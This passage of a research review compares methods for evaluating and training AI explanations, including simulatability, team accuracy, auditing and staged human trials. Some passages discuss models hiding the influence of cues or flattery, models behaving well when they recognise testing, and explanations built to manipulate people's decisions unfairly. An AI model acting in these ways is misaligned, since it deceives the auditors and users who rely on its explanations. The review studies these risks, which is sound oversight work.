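The two studies differ most in what the training rewarded. Hase and Potts checked whether each piece of reasoning led to a correct prediction, and trained the model away from reasoning that didn't. Karvonen and colleagues used simulators only to test the finished explanations. Their models were trained to imitate written reports, and no simulator corrected a model that invented a plausible but false experiment. This may be why the models learned the reports' confident style without becoming as accurate. The Karvonen study therefore doesn't show that rewarding explanations for simulatability makes them misleading.

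Cues are also easier to explain, because when the question contains a professor's opinion, the model can predict that it should state in its reasoning whether the opinion mattered. When Hase and Potts moved the cue to the changed question, the model had to predict which cue to discuss, and it often discussed the wrong one. A long conversation similarly contains many possible causes, so even a true explanation may not cover the edit the simulator has to judge.

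The benefit of an explanation also depends on how strong the simulator is. Strong simulators already predict well from the conversation, so a good explanation helps them less than it would help weak ones, and a bad explanation can turn right predictions into wrong ones. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test may therefore understate what the models learned.

The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Both found little or no consistent benefit when explanations had to cover a wide range of behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues cite the difference between 35 points on cues and 2 points on general questions as a sign that results with cues may overstate how well such methods work in general.

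### What the training might reward besides understanding

Using a score to choose between existing explanations is safer than training explanations to maximise it. Suppose simulation scores and team accuracy both followed a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. The best-scoring of 100 explanations would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on simulation and about 1.25 above average on team accuracy. Picking it would be sensible even though the score is a mediocre guide to team accuracy.

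Training can break this relationship, because it can produce explanations unlike any of the original 100. Training will encourage a feature of an explanation for as long as that feature raises the simulator's accuracy, even if it doesn't help people decide. This could happen in at least four ways, and researchers have direct evidence for only some of them.

Some scoring systems reward explanations that leak the answer, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* showed with class names. We can infer that training without a safeguard would increase leakage, but this has not been shown by Hase and colleagues, who saw leakage fall when they penalised it.

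Asking about a changed input makes leaking harder but not impossible. In the doughnut example, the trained model's explanation included the answer it would have given without the user's opinion, so the simulator only had to copy that answer. This helps someone checking whether a cue influenced the model, but it also means the score can rise a lot without the simulator understanding the model's reasoning in any depth.

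A model might learn phrases that its training simulator interprets correctly but people do not. Hase and colleagues observed a similar gap before any training against the simulator. Human simulators predicted people's answers better than models' answers, and model simulators did the reverse, with an average difference of about 13 points. They warned that training a model and a simulator together might widen this gap, as earlier research had found with other pairs of models. Karvonen and colleagues, who had not trained against any simulator, observed that the same explanation can help one simulator and mislead another. Nobody has shown that training for simulatability makes explanations worse for people while improving them for the simulator.

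**Training for simulatability could make a model simpler but less accurate.** For example, a model that always refused loans would be perfectly predictable. Hase and Potts found that answers became more predictable on two sets of questions, but accuracy usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points. In one check, training on science questions left accuracy on a separate set of science and engineering questions almost unchanged, at 90.2% before and 90.1% after. Hase and colleagues also found no significant loss of accuracy. Stronger training might reduce accuracy much more, but that is an inference and these studies did not find it.

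Even a small loss of model accuracy could matter for decisions. If the 80% accurate loan model in the previous section became 78% accurate, and officers with Explanation A kept accepting 95% of its right advice and 85% of its wrong advice, team accuracy would fall from 79% to 77.4%. To make up for this, an explanation would have to improve the officers' judgement enough to raise team accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points.

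Training can also change what the model relies on. Hase and Potts warn that setting the weight w above 5 can make the model follow cues more often. Reasoning usually corrects the simulator's prediction only when a cue has changed the answer, so the examples with the highest weight train the model both to follow the cue and to acknowledge following it.

A reward based on average prediction accuracy favours common cases. Suppose the loan model, which is 80% accurate, decides 100 applications. Improving prediction accuracy from 90% to 100% on the 80 it gets right adds 8 correct predictions. On the 20 it gets wrong, prediction accuracy would have to rise from 50% to 90% to add as many. If the first improvement is easier, training may neglect the errors that a loan officer most needs to notice.

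This risk is also an inference, since these studies did not report whether training helped more when the model was right. Hase and Potts reduce it somewhat by choosing changed questions on which the simulator would disagree with the model. But either could be wrong when they disagree, so this method doesn't specifically target the model's errors.

### The effect on human decisions is untested

None of these studies went on to test people making decisions with the trained model's advice. Lage and colleagues measured how quickly people could simulate a model. Fernandes and colleagues asked people which explanations were more plausible. Hase and Potts, and Karvonen and colleagues, used language models as the simulators. The effect on team accuracy is therefore untested. It could be positive where the explanation reveals that the model relied on a reason a person can see is bad, as in the lung-scan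 example in the previous section.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explanations for human decisions and then tested them on people. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers first collected 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers, who saw each text with a list of features to look for. Leading language models generated these lists, but the volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time.

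Shu and colleagues used the judgements to train a small model that predicted how likely people were to call a text AI-written after reading a given explanation. If q is the predicted chance that a person will answer correctly, the reward for the explanation was:

reward = max(1 + log q, −5)

The logarithm heavily penalises explanations that would lead nearly everyone to the wrong answer, and the lower limit stops a few extreme predictions from dominating the training. In a randomised experiment, people who saw the trained explanations had an estimated accuracy of 63.7%. This was 8 to 12 points higher than with explanations from several other methods, including training a model to classify the texts itself and training it to write explanations that another AI preferred.

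This experiment did not train for simulatability, because the reward depended on people's answers to the real question, not their predictions of the AI. It also didn't compare the two kinds of training, so it can't show that training for simulatability would have done worse. The explanations told people what to look for without giving the AI's verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training helps people decide when to accept advice.

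### When predictability is the aim

The objections about team accuracy matter less to someone auditing a model, who wants to know what it will do. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Self-CTRL* with a model whose stated rule is to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a bad rule, since the model would refuse a history student and help a poisoner. But an explanation can be very useful for auditing even when the rule it describes is bad, because if the model does follow that rule, the auditor knows exactly where it will go wrong.

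Pres and colleagues trained a model to describe how it handled different kinds of sensitive request, such as those that invite hate speech. The model wrote a rule for each kind and separately responded to real requests. Copies of the model judged whether the responses fitted the rules, and training rewarded the rules that the responses fitted. A separate auditing model then used the rules to predict which requests the model would refuse, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 92%.

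They also tried the reverse, keeping the rules fixed and training the model to follow them. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the model's failure rate fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and it did not refuse substantially more harmless requests. Making a model more predictable can therefore be an improvement in itself, if the rule it learns to follow is good.

Hase and Potts have a similar purpose, since an auditor may want to know whether a model followed a leaked answer key or flattered the user. A rise in detection from 12% to 87% is valuable for this purpose, whether or not it helps anyone make a loan decision. But the gains cover only some influences, so an auditor who relied on the trained reasoning could still miss many cases in which a cue had turned the model against an answer.

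When the suspected influence is easy to remove, the auditor can also remove it and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues point out that explanations are most valuable when this check is unavailable, for example when an auditor suspects that a model behaved well because it privately recognised that it was being tested. This kind of training needs changed inputs with known outcomes to calculate the reward, so its success on cues may not extend to those cases.

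## How to choose the measure and the training target for a given use

The right measure depends on the question a person is using the explanation to answer. A loan officer who can see the model's recommendation has to decide whether it is right. A compliance officer checking the same model wants to know how it will treat other applicants, and a simulation test directly measures how well people can predict that.

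| Use | Question the person faces | Measure that answers it | Role left for simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case advice, output visible | Is this recommendation right? | Team accuracy, with separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice | Early screening only |
| Handing over a task before seeing the output | Will the AI get this one right? | Accuracy across all tasks, whether kept or handed over | Large, if the person can also judge the right answer |
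| Auditing a model | What will it do with other inputs? | Counterfactual simulation on the inputs that matter | The main measure |
| Debugging a model | What causes its errors? | Share of planted faults found | Partial |
| Reviewing a model's reasoning | Is the reasoning sound, and did it produce the answer? | Share of planted mistakes and hidden influences found | Covers influences, not soundness |
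| Contesting a decision | Was it based on a mistake, and what would change it? | Share of faulty decisions overturned, and counterfactual simulation on the person's own case | Covers what would change the decision |

The measures for handing over tasks, reviewing reasoning and contesting decisions follow from the person's question, not from trials that compared different measures.

Debugging requires more than predicting a model's outputs. A developer might predict perfectly that a model will refuse self-employed applicants without finding the mislabelled training data that causes the refusals. In their work on SimEvals, Chen and colleagues therefore evaluated explanations separately for forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and debugging.

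High simulatability doesn't show someone reviewing a model's reasoning that the reasoning is sound, because a model can follow bad reasoning very predictably. Counterfactual Simulation Training helps reveal whether a cue swayed the answer. To measure whether reviewers notice unsound reasoning, a researcher could insert mistakes and count how many the reviewers find.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide applications, and it refuses an applicant because of a missed payment. If she did make the payment, she can appeal with a receipt, whether or not she can predict the model's other decisions. If she did miss it, she may want to know whether a year of punctual payments would lead to an approval. Counterfactual simulation suits this question well because she needs to predict the model's decision for a changed input.

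### Telling people where the AI errs

For case-by-case advice, some researchers have tried to improve reliance directly. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) told participants how often an AI was right about similar cases. The AI predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, with 80% accuracy. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the AI would be wrong, used the tree to group the Californians, and showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group beside each prediction. The 272 participants each made 40 judgements and learned after each one whether they were right.

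| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The 1-point difference between them could easily be due to chance, so information about the AI's weaknesses worked about as well as a confidence score, which most models can already supply. With about 55 people in each group, even the 2.5-point advantage over the prediction alone could be due to chance.

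The experiment couldn't show which of the two signals is better at flagging errors, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which the signals agreed. Both were suitably low for half of the AI's errors and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw the AI's accuracy on similar people had about 45% lower odds of accepting an error when the figure was low, but about 88% higher odds when it was high. Unreliable signals can therefore make people more likely to accept errors, and errors are hard to predict. The decision tree, trained on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, was only 66% accurate.

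### Showing explanations only when trust is too low or too high

The effect of an explanation can also depend on when people see it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had lay people answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned which answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

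Trust affected whether doctors changed their minds after initially disagreeing with the AI. They switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed some participants an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their trust was 4 or lower. This reduced underreliance at those moments by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. Other participants saw reasons the AI might be wrong only when their trust was above 8. This reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing the supporting explanations all the time did not bring similar gains, and it made the doctors less accurate.

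The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy was 67.8% with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without them.

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In another experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. The groups may also not be fully comparable at moments of low trust, because earlier explanations could have changed which participants still had low trust.

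The method is hard to use outside an experiment because people had to report their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to infer trust from each person's interactions, but their estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.51 at most and often missed moments of low or high trust.

### Training explanations on the decisions people make

Developers can also train explanations on decision accuracy itself, though an early version of this idea shows a danger in it. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, collected decisions from 42 to 80 people on each of four tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. They trained a small neural network to predict what a person would decide after seeing the case, the AI's recommendation and an explanation that weighted each feature.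 They then searched for feature weights that would steer people towards a target decision, which they calculated by combining the AI's prediction with an unaided person's answer.

People made more accurate decisions with these explanations than with LIME or SHAP in three of the four tasks. In the remaining task, spotting toxic text, they were already more than 80% accurate.

But the weights did not describe how the AI worked. The search for them started from random numbers and never queried the AI, and it required only that the weights favour the AI's recommendation overall. When Li and Yin chose targets biased against particular groups, the same method made people's decisions significantly less fair in three tasks. People rated these explanations no less transparent or useful than the genuine ones.

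Shu and colleagues' newer method for training explanations that help people recognise AI-written text needs far more human judgements, which took four months to collect. When the researchers used a language model's judgements instead, people who saw the resulting explanations were 55.1% accurate, compared with 63.7% for the original method. The language model was a poor substitute because it identified 76.4% of the texts correctly, while people did barely better than chance.

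The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the trained explanations helped overall. Shu and colleagues also trained a model to classify the texts on its own, and it was right 85.7% of the time. Someone who only wanted accurate classifications would do better to use that model's answers.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, avoided collecting human decisions for training. They rewarded a language model for pointing out evidence that the existing advice had missed. If R is again the average score of an ideal decision-maker with the information in brackets, then:

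value of the evidence = R(advice and evidence) − R(advice)

In an experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large group of annotators, and the advice was the view of one demographic group among them. People were right 49.8% of the time with the advice alone and 60.9% of the time when they also saw the evidence. Adding a trained model's direct prediction did not help (48.2%), even though it was at least as informative in principle.

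This method can miss relevant evidence too. Two physicians found most of its evidence about heart patients relevant, but one noticed that it had overlooked a patient's history of heart problems. It can also discard findings that are rare in the training data. A developer may have to retrain it when the advice changes.

None of these three studies compared its method with training for simulatability. A developer whose users will audit a model should still train for simulatability, because explanations like Li and Yin's could badly mislead an auditor. For case-by-case advice, decision accuracy is the more direct target if the developer has correct answers and can afford the human data. A simulation test can then check whether the explanations still contain any true information about the model.

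### Fraud detection and paper matching

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) recommends defining a concrete use first, then choosing which explanations to test. It also recommends including alternatives that are not explanations, and starting with tests that need few resources to narrow the options. It describes two projects that took this approach.

The first study was with Feedzai, whose software helps analysts detect fraudulent online purchases. The researchers had real analysts and past transactions with known outcomes, so they could test decisions directly. The analysts did not make better decisions with explanations from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter than with the model's score alone.

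In the other project, the task was to match papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. Conference organisers are busy, so the researchers worked with an expert in peer review to design a simpler matching task for other participants. Standard explanations made people more confident but less accurate. The researchers then highlighted similar passages in the two documents, and people did better than with standard explanations or with the model's score alone. The highlights describe the documents rather than the model, so a researcher who considered only explanations of the model would not have tested them.

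### A staged evaluation

An evaluator can save money by running the cheapest tests first and deciding in advance which results would stop or redirect the work. Before running any tests, the evaluator can use the framework by Guo and colleagues to check whether better use of the available information would improve decisions enough to matter.

| Stage | What to compare | What should stop or redirect the work |
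|---|---|---|
| Simulation screen | Predictions with the explanation, without it, and with a version that only leaks the label | If the leaking version wins, fix the test. If there is no gain, drop the explanation for auditing, or try another screen if it is meant for checking answers. |
| Pilot with many AI errors | Acceptance of right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation | If acceptance of both rises equally, the explanation is merely persuasive. If people reject wrong advice but still answer wrongly, they need help finding the right answer. |
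| Trial at the real error rate | People alone, the AI alone, and people with advice, with confidence scores and with explanations | If explanations do no better than confidence scores, use the scores. If the team does worse than the AI alone, consider automating some decisions. |

Failing a simulation screen shouldn't automatically rule out an explanation meant for checking answers, since such an explanation can help without making the model more predictable. A fairer screen would test how well a simulator who sees the AI's answer can judge whether it is correct, with and without the explanation. It should use questions the simulator can't answer alone.

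The pilot needs plenty of AI errors, and these can be real ones. Cohen and colleagues selected questions on which their AI had been wrong 40% of the time. They also ran a small study in which 27 people solved visual puzzles. Accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. A result like this in a pilot would be a good reason to redesign the explanation before paying for a full trial.

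A pilot can also make an explanation look better than it would be in normal use. Suppose half of the loan model's recommendations in a pilot are wrong, and an explanation lowers officers' acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 35% and of right advice from 90% to 86%.

| AI accuracy | Team accuracy without explanation | Team accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pilot) | 70.0% | 75.5% |
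| 80% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 88.0% | 85.0% |

The explanation improves team accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The bank could still show it when the model has low confidence in its recommendation, since errors are more common in those cases. The bank would need to test this separately, because officers may behave differently if they see explanations only for those cases.

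The final trial should involve the intended users. In *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 study of AI advice for judging tutors' praise of students, experienced tutors often overrode correct advice, while people without tutoring experience followed it more consistently. A trial with lay people would therefore have overestimated how much the advice helped tutors. Explanations also slowed participants down without significantly improving their performance, so a trial should record time as well as accuracy.

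A short trial may miss benefits that take time to appear. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) shows mathematically that directing people to informative facts they don't yet know how to use can lower accuracy at first but raise it once they learn.

The trial can also test whether to automate some decisions. Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy their larger puzzle experiment would have had if the AI's answer had been used whenever the AI clearly favoured one option, and the person's answer otherwise. It would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people themselves. They made this calculation after the experiment, so the rule would need testing on new cases.

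### When a full trial is too expensive

Few organisations can run a full trial for every explanation they consider. Feedzai's analysts had to take time away from their normal work, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't recruit enough doctors to test an overconfident AI. A trial's result may also apply only to the task tested. Cohen and colleagues found that written explanations helped with law school admission questions but not with visual puzzles. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that little research on narrative explanations measures how well people decide, and the difficulty of running trials may be one reason.

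A proxy can still help an evaluator choose which explanations to test on people. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied SimEvals to the fraud task and, like the experiment with analysts, found no significant difference between the three explanation methods. This is only modest support for using SimEvals to screen explanations, because a test too weak to detect any difference would have produced the same result.

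Simulation tests are also easy enough to repeat whenever a developer updates a model. A sharp fall in the score could mean that the explanations no longer match the model's behaviour. A stable score wouldn't show that the previous trial's results still apply, because the new model could be just as predictable but make different mistakes. The bank would also need to check the new model's errors on past loans, and run another pilot if the errors had changed.
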